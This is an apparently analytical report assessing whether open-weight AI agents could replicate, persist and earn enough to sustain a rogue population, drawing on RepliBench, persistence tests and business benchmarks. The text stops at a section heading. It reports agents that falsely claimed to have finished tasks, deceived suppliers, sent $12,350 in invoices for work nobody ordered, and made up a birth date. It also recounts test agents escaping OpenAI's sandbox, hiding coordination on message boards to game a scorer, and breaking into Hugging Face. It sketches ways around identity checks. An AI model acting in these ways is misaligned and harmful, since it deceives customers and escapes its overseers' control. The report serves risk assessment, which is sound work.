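AISI began with the whole job of spreading across the internet without human help, and kept dividing it until each piece was small enough to test. This produced 20 families of tasks in four areas, with 86 individual tasks according to the paper's summary. (The announcement gives both 86 and 65.)

| Area | What the agent needs to do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a model's weights out of a guarded system | Move weights to another server despite security measures |
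| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Sign up with a cloud company |
| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Start a copy that can start further copies |
| Persistence | Keep its machines and stay out of human control | Build a system that coordinates many machines |

Where possible, AISI simulated outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors. An agent that passes can work through a sign-up process, but a real company might still reject it or suspend its account later.

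Open-weight models can skip the first area, obtaining weights. This removes one of the main obstacles in the 2025 results, where the tested models had trouble getting weights past realistic security.

### The results of April 2025

In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues scored each model on whether it succeeded at a task at least once in ten attempts. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks.

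Best-of-ten scoring is generous because a task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A score of 50% corresponds to a success rate of between 7% and 50% per attempt, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Whether this scoring is fair depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that fails to install a program loses about an hour and can start again, but if it fails an identity check, the company may block it and check the next applicant more closely.

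The models did best at tasks with a well-defined interface. They navigated cloud companies' websites, rented suitably sized machines and handled cryptocurrency payments. They struggled to set up agents that kept running reliably, and they failed the identity check completely. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

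Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability. In some runs, the model said it had finished a task when it had done nothing, skipped a part that looked unethical, or noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue. The scores may therefore understate what a model retrained not to refuse could do.

Neither the announcement nor the paper's summary gives a score for any open-weight model. Both describe the tested models only as "frontier", and the one model the summary names is closed.

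### Identity checks

Banks, payment companies and some cloud companies run "know your customer" checks, which require new customers to prove who they are. RepliBench includes a simple version of this check, in which the agent has to pass as a person who does not exist. Many of the identity documents the models produced were crude drawings.

AISI expected later models to do much better because image generators had improved since it ran the tests. The barrier depends at least as much on image generators as on the language model running the agent, so halting new language models would not preserve it. Real checks can be much stricter than the simulated one, for example by requiring live video or comparing the document with official records.

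An agent might also avoid the identity check by renting from one of the hosts that ask for little identification, or by running on stolen machines, which require no accounts. AISI limited its conclusion to agents "without human enablers", but someone who launches agents for profit can open the first account in a few minutes. The check would therefore matter more later, when the population needs hundreds of accounts and its founder has left.

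In the formula for rented compute, identity checks raise k, the cost of starting a copy, and probably d, the daily chance of losing a machine.

### From 5% to 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These figures are average success rates over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than the best-of-ten scores from April, so the two sets are not directly comparable. The text does not list the 11 families, so the rise does not show that any model had passed the identity check.

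The best scores from the third quarter of 2025 were 84% for obtaining compute, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for persistence and 46% for replicating onto compute. These scores may come from different models.

Copying was the weakest area, although much older models had copied themselves in tests at Fudan. The RepliBench example is probably harder than Fudan's version because the agent has to get copies running across a network, and each copy has to be able to repeat the task.

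This time the tests included open-weight models, which appear in the chart of results over time, but the text gives no figures for them. Both models that scored above 60% were closed.

AISI's list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no new RepliBench results, so the newest public scores are more than a year old. A study on the list shows that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that, on a software engineering benchmark in late 2024, the best harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. An old score for an open-weight model may therefore understate what the same weights can do today.

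### Staying online

In RepliBench's published example of a persistence task, the agent must follow a fixed specification to build a system that coordinates a network of machines. The agent can pass by building a system that works on the day of the test. To estimate d, researchers would have to leave the system running for weeks while they closed accounts and broke machines, and then count what was left.

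*SOCK* tests persistence on a smaller scale. Eight models each attempted five tasks, such as keeping a program running after the agent had finished, scheduling a restart, or copying a file to a neighbouring container. The open-weight GLM-4.5 passed all five, as did two of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed only two each.

GLM-4.5 was probably not a much better system administrator than GPT-5. Each model seems to have had one try per task, and the instructions were deliberately indirect by default. Luck and differences in how the models read the instructions may therefore explain much of the gap. The containers also had only 2 gigabytes of memory, far too little for GLM-4.5's weights, so the agent copied its program but not its model. The benchmark leaves out earning money and buying computing power because these are hard to simulate, although its developers consider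 them central to the higher levels of persistence.

The Kubernetes experiment by Zhang and colleagues is still the most relevant test of open-weight models against active removal. Most of the models tested failed, but they date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why passing every part does not prove the whole

AISI designed RepliBench mainly to rule out replication. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, at least by the routes the benchmark covers. AISI does not claim that being able to do every task means a model can replicate.

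Suppose the chain has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If failures are independent and the agent cannot retry, it completes the chain 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Retries raise this rate a great deal.

| Success rate per try | One try per step | Two tries per step | Three tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% | 52% |
| 75% | 6% | 52% | 85% |
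| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |

A model that scores 60% on average could be almost useless or fairly dangerous, depending on how many of its mistakes it can undo. It can retry a failed installation, but it may not be able to try again after a company flags its payment as fraud.

The table also assumes that a second try has the same chance of success as the first, which is often untrue. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent faced ten steps drawn at random from such tasks, the chance that none was in the always-failed group would be only 1.7% (two-thirds to the tenth power). In all other cases, even unlimited retries would not get the agent through all ten steps.

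A step that the model always fails will stop every copy in a population, unless there is a way around it. But if the model can reliably do every step, nearly all the copies will succeed, because they run the same weights and can reuse the same scripts. The average score on a set of tasks does not show which of these cases applies.

### Inferring open-weight scores from the lag

No RepliBench scores have been published for current open-weight models, so the best available method is to estimate them from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Two closed models had passed 60% by summer 2025. With a ten-month lag, open-weight models would have reached that level by about spring or early summer 2026, or sooner if the lag was shorter.

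Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed models vary. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used a general capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up slightly from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported longer lags. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

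AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public test questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

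| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General index, best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
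| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Even the longest of these lags supports the inference about RepliBench, and so do the index scores. Epoch AI gives the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest closed models of spring 2025, scores 147.3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap, but GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models have come out since Kimi K2.6.

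The assumption that skill at replication improves along with other abilities is weak. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in Palisade's 26 runs, even though Epoch AI scores the model's hosted version at 144.9, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The lag is also only for the best open-weight models, which a population may be unable to run. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of that month. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion weights and is the largest open model yet. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need about fifteen 96-gigabyte cards, and renting them would cost roughly $500 a day at typical November prices. Models that fit on one card are further behind.

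### Why the lag may be longer on long tasks

Keeping a population alive is a long task, and open-weight models seem to do worse on long tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they lagged four months behind closed models on a set of mainstream benchmarks but up to eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that developers who are behind may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may have particular trouble with long tasks.

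On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tuning for the public test, or leaked answers, could explain why the gap is smaller there. But PortBench may also just be harder, since easy tests leave the better model little room to pull ahead.

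The evidence on long tasks comes mainly from hacking tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

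Small differences in per-step reliability, compounded over the chain, could explain much of this gap. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that completed the chain 10% of the time would get each step right about 93% of the time, and one that completed it 70% of the time would get each step right about 99% of the time. The two models would have nearly the same score on a benchmark of single steps.

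Open-weight models are improving at this kind of work. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much more reliably than earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in one of the company's test suites. Kimi K3 made progress on a harder suite but had no confirmed successes.

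### Time horizons of open-weight models

Time horizons would be the most useful measure here, because METR's argument that models were not yet capable of rogue replication rested on them. But METR has measured few open-weight models. In a preliminary evaluation, it found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models from late 2024. The update log on METR's main page runs to May 2026, and the last open-weight model in it is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. METR says it has limited capacity, and for open models it must also find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the test data.

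A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* gives Kimi K2's time horizon as 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier. If the figure is right, by the end of 2025 an open-weight model had caught up with the best performer in the April 2025 RepliBench results, at least on METR's mostly software-related tasks.

The commenter gives a time horizon of 15 minutes for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, rather than half the time. Extending the same curve to 99% gives about 40 seconds, although METR does not report horizons at that level because measuring them accurately would require many more short tasks. An agent maintaining its own server needs a success rate closer to 99% than to 50% on any task where it could make a mistake that it cannot undo.

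Current open-weight models should do much better. If GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 on long tasks as well as overall, its time horizon would probably exceed the 2 hours 42 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older model. That is still well below the 20 hours that METR associated with setting up a model to survive hardware failures. Kimi K3 succeeded once at a 20-hour attack, which suggests that the best open-weight models can occasionally finish work of that length, but a hacking exercise does not measure their time horizon.

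### What current open-weight models can probably do

| Skill | Evidence from open-weight models | Likely position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing up for and renting a machine on a simulated site | None published; inferred from closed models | Probably present |
| Making cryptocurrency payments | None published; inferred from closed models | Probably present |
| Installing and starting a copy of the model | Several direct experiments | Present, but not yet reliable without scripts |
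| Passing an identity check | None published | Unmeasured |
| Keeping a model running for weeks | None published | Unmeasured |
| Surviving active removal | One simplified test of older models, which mostly failed | Unmeasured in current models |
| Opening an account, paying for a machine and replacing lost copies in one test | None published | Unmeasured |

The first two judgements are fairly safe. Closed models could already do these things in spring 2025, and open-weight models have had time to catch up even if they lag by ten months. But both tests used simulated services, and a real company's fraud checks could stop an agent that does well in a simulation.

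Keeping a model running for weeks is the hardest skill to judge, because it depends on rare mistakes that a short test is unlikely to reveal. An agent with a 1% chance each day of irreparably breaking its own installation would pass a one-day test 99% of the time, but only about 41% of such agents would still be running after three months. In the rented-compute example, where 5% of copies already disappear each day, losing an extra 1% a day would lower the replacement number from 2.8 to about 2.3. Losing an extra 10% a day would lower it to about 0.9, and the population would die out, even though each agent would still have a 90% chance of passing the one-day test.

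## Evidence on whether open-weight agents can earn more than they cost

An agent on a rented machine needs income, however good it is at system administration. In the rented-compute example, it had to earn $41 a day, with $36 for the machine and $5 towards a replacement. Several groups have measured what agents earn from running a business, freelancing or trading, mostly with closed models. None of these tests has shown an open-weight agent making money from real customers.

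| Test | Money | Best open-weight result | Best closed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine, one simulated year | Simulated | GLM-5.2: $7,814 profit | GPT-6 Astra: $15,015 profit |
| New online businesses, 77 hours | Real | Not tested | GPT-6.2 Astra: average loss of $89 |
| New online businesses, 72 hours | Real | Qwen 3.8 (weights promised): no revenue | No revenue from customers |
| Freelance projects | None changed hands | Not tested | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% good enough to sell |
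| Cryptocurrency trading, 2025 | Real | DeepSeek V3.1: gain of about 5% | Qwen3 Max: gain of about 22% |

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs is a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with refunds. Some suppliers overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. The agent owes $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

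The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The open-weight GLM-5.2 finished with $8,314, slightly ahead of the closed Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also closed, leads with $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*.

Without the starting money, GLM-5.2 made $7,814 in the year, or about $21 a day. This leaves out the cost of running the model.

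Simulated profits probably overstate real ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three closed models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A real supplier would eventually stop delivering. Open-weight models also have mixed results in simulations of larger companies. GLM-5 multiplied its starting money in one, while the newer GLM-5.2 lost most of its money in another.

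### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an AI agent on a real business with Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon Labs' staff handled the goods, as The Decoder describes. The shop lost money, and employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

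The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which are also closed models. It gave the agent better software for tracking customers and added machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal mistakes and manipulation by customers remained a problem. At another such machine, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock.

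Paying for premises and staff makes it harder to earn a profit. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in April 2026, each run by an agent. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that both were losing money in September, mainly because of rent and wages. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a local reporter's account of visiting the shop that month and finding no customers and nothing useful to buy.

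Project Vend's profits show that a closed model from 2025 could manage prices and stock tolerably well when people did the physical work. They are little evidence about whether an agent could find its own customers, because the machine was in an office full of curious ones. An agent working online would have neither those customers nor someone to fill the machine, though it would also save a shop assistant's wages.

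### New online businesses

In 2026, two groups tested whether open-weight agents can earn more than they cost. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models received $300, a computer, a bank account, a payment account and an email address, and had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One was Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Gryc's *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling* (2026) reported in July that Qwen 3.8's weights would be public within weeks.

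The seven agents attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. They spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on running the models. Running costs alone were about $133 per agent per day, nearly four times the A100's $36. Most agents also chose to sleep for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

Qwen set up a service that checked people's code and advertised it by email until its email providers blocked it. It then billed strangers $12,350 in 50 invoices for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices when people complained. The run earned nothing, but someone might have paid if the invoices had not been cancelled. One payment of the average invoice, $247, would have covered nearly seven days' rent on an A100, though it might also have led the payment company to close the account.

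Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, took over an existing phone app for 24 hours. It gained five users but earned no revenue, and its funds fell from $350 to $250.50.

The newest test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. Three closed models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours, for a total loss of $2,742. That total excludes the cost of running the models, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent very little.

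Fable's results are more encouraging. Its five businesses made 11 sales worth $698, mostly of funeral programmes and energy reports for builders. That is about $44 per business per day, more than the daily rent of an A100, but Fable spent more on advertising than it took in. It turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, with the same spending, sales would have been about $1,640 and the five businesses would have lost about $70 in total.

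Three days is a short trial for a new business, and people also lose money at first. Andon Labs also banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, and a rogue agent could ignore those rules. But the Bottleneck agents ignored rules like these and sold nothing. The strongest closed models of December 2026 could not break even, so an open-weight model probably could not either in the same test.

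### Freelance work

Freelancing requires no stock and little advertising, and an agent could do most of it from a single machine. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects from Upwork freelancers, including floor plans, animations, sound editing and data analysis. The average project was worth $632.60 and took a professional 28.9 hours, though the median value was $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

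The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index began in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's November figure of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

Multiplying these rates by the value of a project gives the expected income from one attempt.

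| Model (all closed) | Work good enough to sell | Income per attempt at $632.60 | Income per attempt at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

In the July tests, the agents could spend up to $50 per project on running the model, or $150 for Fable 5. At the median price, all three July models could easily have cost more than they earned. At the average price, Opus 4.8 would have roughly broken even if it had spent its whole budget.

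Neither the July leaderboard nor the November comparison includes an open-weight model. With a lag of four to ten months, the best open-weight models should now roughly match closed models from between February and August, which suggests a rate of roughly 4% to 16%. The top of that range is plausible. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) puts the open-weight Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5 on a general index, at about a fifth of the cost. Kimi K3's developer has since announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with weights due on 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

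However, renting machines for a model as large as Kimi K3 costs roughly $500 a day. At a 15.8% success rate and the average price, its agents would have to attempt five projects a day to pay the rent. About four of the five clients would receive work they could not use, and few platforms would keep a freelancer with that record for long.

An agent could improve its odds by taking only the kinds of work it does well. Early successes on the index clustered in sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. An agent could also discard poor work before delivering it, but models are bad at recognizing poor work. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent grade the projects, it passed two to three times as many of the newer models' projects as human judges did.

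The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do, because it excludes projects that require direct contact with the client and does not require agents to win the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that because the tasks are so self-contained, even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job. Tests on ordinary office work support this argument. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

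### Trading

An agent that earns money by trading doesn't need customers. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 gained about 5%. Alibaba's closed Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and the other four models, all closed, lost between 30% and 63%.

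DeepSeek's gain comes to about $29 a day before the cost of running the model. But trading profits depend on the starting money, which the organisers supplied. An agent with $1,000 and the same rate of return would make $2.90 a day. It would need about $14,000 to earn $41 a day.

The gain may also have been luck. If such an account typically moves by 5% a day, which is plausible for trading with borrowed money, chance would often move it by 20% in either direction over 17 days. It would take more than three years of daily results to show reliably that a trader with DeepSeek's average gain was better than one who breaks even. Contests a few weeks long can show that a model can place trades and avoid immediate ruin, and four of the six models barely managed that.

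### Fraud and theft

Agents that break the law have more ways to make money. In one test, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, agents searched simulated copies of about 2,800 recently launched cryptocurrency programs for unknown flaws that would allow theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both closed-weight models, each found two flaws, together worth about $3,700. Running GPT-5 for the search cost about $3,500, so the profit would have been roughly $200.

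In the year since that result, models have become much better at finding security flaws and cheaper to run, so the margin is probably larger today. However, other thieves have the same models, and each program can be emptied only once.

Average income is also a poor guide to whether theft could sustain a population, because a few large successes can outweigh many failures. A million dollars would keep 67 copies running for a year at $41 a day each. A population could lose money for months and then run for years on the proceeds of one large theft, provided the copies shared the money and nobody froze it. The formula for rented compute uses averages, so it would miss this possibility, especially when the population is small.

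### A month's income against a month's rent

Renting an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour costs $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. GLM-5.2's simulated profit of $7,814 a year comes to $642 over the same period. Even at that simulated profit, an agent running one vending machine would fall $78 to $798 short of the GPU cost every 30 days.

GLM-5.2 is also too large for one A100. Renting a server that can run a trillion-parameter model costs about $200 a day, or $6,000 for 30 days, and an agent would need to operate ten vending machines to cover that cost.

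One computer could probably run 15 vending machines, which would bring in about $9,600 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year of running one machine. A computer producing 50 tokens a second writes about 1.6 billion tokens a year, enough for 15 machines even at the higher estimate. Reading emails and web pages would use up some of this capacity, but running several agents at once would add more.

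The agent could also buy its tokens from a company that hosts the model. Kimchi lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open-weight model, at 28 cents per million output tokens, so a year's output for one vending machine would cost less than $30. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million, according to Amplifying, or $900 to $1,500 a year for the same output. Both yearly costs are far below GLM-5.2's simulated income, though the agent would also have to pay for the text it reads. The bill would be lower, but every copy would depend on a company that could close its account.

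An agent that could earn in the real world what GLM-5.2 earned in the simulation could therefore pay its computing costs. The difficulty would be finding fifteen suitable locations and someone to fill the machines. No real business run by an open-weight agent has a documented profit to put into the formula. An agent with no income has a replacement number of zero unless the founder pays for the copies. The $300 that Bottleneck Labs gave each agent would rent an A100 for about eight days.

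### Fees, failed jobs and late payment

Suppose an agent finds customers and sells $50 of work a day, as in the rented-compute example. The replacement number R in that example was 2.8, assuming the agent kept all the money and received it immediately.

| Deduction from $50 of daily sales | Income per day | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | 2.8 |
| Platform keeps 10% | $45.00 | 1.8 |
| Platform keeps 10%, and 10% of the rest goes in refunds | $40.50 | 0.9 |
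| No fees, but customers pay a week late and unpaid money is lost with the copy | $34.92 | 0 |

Ordinary fees and a modest rate of failed jobs are enough to make a growing population shrink. In the last row, the agent cannot pay its rent. Each copy has a 5% chance of disappearing each day, so 30% disappear before receiving a payment due in a week.

Late payment does less damage if the money goes to an account that still exists after the copy shuts down. R then stays at 2.8, but the population grows more slowly because each new copy needs cash to cover its rent until its first payment. With a two-week delay and rent of $36 a day, that adds about $500 to the $100 starting cost.

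If fees and refunds each take 10% and two weeks' unpaid earnings are lost with each copy, an agent has to sell about $104 of work a day to keep the population steady. In Andon Labs' test, Claude Fable 5.2 sold about $44 a day per business, with the help of expensive advertising.

### Getting paid without a legal identity

Some people doubt that a rogue agent could earn anything, since software cannot open a bank account, sign a contract or sue a customer who refuses to pay. The real-money tests do not refute this, because people opened all the accounts. In Andon Labs' December test, GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth, but Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. These refusals therefore depend on training, which anyone who has an open-weight model can change.

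An agent can use digital currency without a bank, since anyone can create a wallet without showing identification. Closed models could already make digital currency payments in RepliBench in 2025, and a few agents with their own funds have appeared in public. But most people who hire a freelancer or buy a funeral programme pay by card or through a platform that checks its sellers. An agent that accepts only digital currency therefore has a much smaller market, and its customers will include many who are trying to avoid scrutiny themselves.

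A human intermediary with a bank account could give the agent access to ordinary customers by receiving their payments, keeping a share and passing on the rest. In the example, the agent could give up at most 18% of its $50 a day before the population began to shrink. An intermediary who knew that the agent could not go to court might well demand more, or keep everything. The person who launches the population could also leave behind a working account, which the agents could use for free until the bank closed it.

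Agents without a legal identity can still be paid, but earning money is much harder for them. With margins as thin as those in the example, that could be enough to make the population die out.

### Competition from lawful agents

If an open-weight agent can do a job, so can lawful businesses using the same model or a better one. They will compete on price, and the price may fall until a rogue agent can no longer cover its costs.

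Even with an equally good model, a rogue population must earn more than a lawful operator to keep running. In the rented-compute example, a lawful operator pays $36 a day for the machine and rarely loses it, so it can stay in business on slightly more than $36 a day. The rogue population needs $41 a day, or about $51 if an intermediary keeps a fifth of the revenue.

Lawful competitors also tend to arrive first, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. By the time a rogue agent can do a new kind of work, companies may have been selling it cheaply for half a year. Many of those companies will be using inexpensive models. Minevich (2026) writes in *The AI 'death zone' is here* that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, carry more than 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Closed models are getting cheaper too. Anthropic's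 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price cut to $40 per million output tokens.

Prices do not fall to cost everywhere, though. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting but that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This suggests clients still pay well for some work involving AI, perhaps because they want a person to direct it. A lawful business also has costs that a rogue agent avoids, such as supervising its agents and answering complaints. Ten minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time per agent per day would cancel the $5 advantage in the example.

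The argument is therefore fairly strong for routine, lawful work on rented machines, where it may be the main reason to doubt that a rogue population could cover its costs. It is much weaker for agents on stolen machines, because they pay no rent and can undercut anyone. It is also weak for fraud and theft, where lawful businesses don't compete. The agents would instead compete with human criminals, many of whom can use the same open-weight models and already have bank accounts.

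## What has been observed outside the laboratory

If honest work barely covers an agent's costs, self-supporting agents should be rare. Nobody has publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population. The closest cases are agents that escaped during companies' tests in 2026 and agents that people gave a digital wallet and told to cover their own costs.

Sourbut sorts rogue AI activity into four types: break-ins, break-outs, full escape and insider infiltration. In a break-in, an agent gets into somebody else's system without permission. In a break-out, it leaves the closed environment it is supposed to work in. Both have happened. Full escape and insider infiltration had not happened by 9 October 2026, although Sourbut thinks they may be near. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 3 December 2026) still describes the year's events as agents breaking out of tests and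 reaching real systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and then broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages and reasoning.

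METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that other agents were downloading software from the same internal server, and they started leaving messages for each other on it. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the server, and about 700 of them joined an attack.

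The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to generate the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to also read a record of how they got them. They attacked another company to get around this check. METR understands that OpenAI never set up the check, so the answers would have passed anyway.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the software server. They then found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and on 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to parts of several clusters.

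The agents ran on two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The internal model did most of the work.

### What the agents gained and how it ended

The agents gained a lot of access but very little that would have kept them running. They ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. They took over a machine that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it to run code and reach the internet. Some tried to open new accounts, but OpenAI told METR that it had seen none succeed. OpenAI's description of the intrusion doesn't mention the agents gaining money or copying model weights.

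The agents did not multiply either. All of the roughly 1,200 came from test runs that OpenAI had started, and neither investigation describes an agent starting another copy of its model. The population's replacement number was zero.

Many of the runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at the same time early on 12 July. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI took longer to clear its own systems. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected cluster. By 23 July they had shut down the research model's work and secured its weights, except for one little-used version that they found six days later.

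The agents' access still worked after they had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control.

Something similar had already happened that month. OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI notes that the research model was trained while agents were using an earlier board. The model may therefore have learned to use message boards during training, in which case the behaviour was stored in its weights and did not depend on any individual agent continuing to run.

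The formulas for the replacement number don't account for this kind of persistence, because they count only running copies. A population could die out and leave behind stolen passwords, hidden accounts and notes that would help the next one. But someone would still have to launch that next population. OpenAI launched the new agents itself, without realising what they would find.

### What carries over to open-weight models

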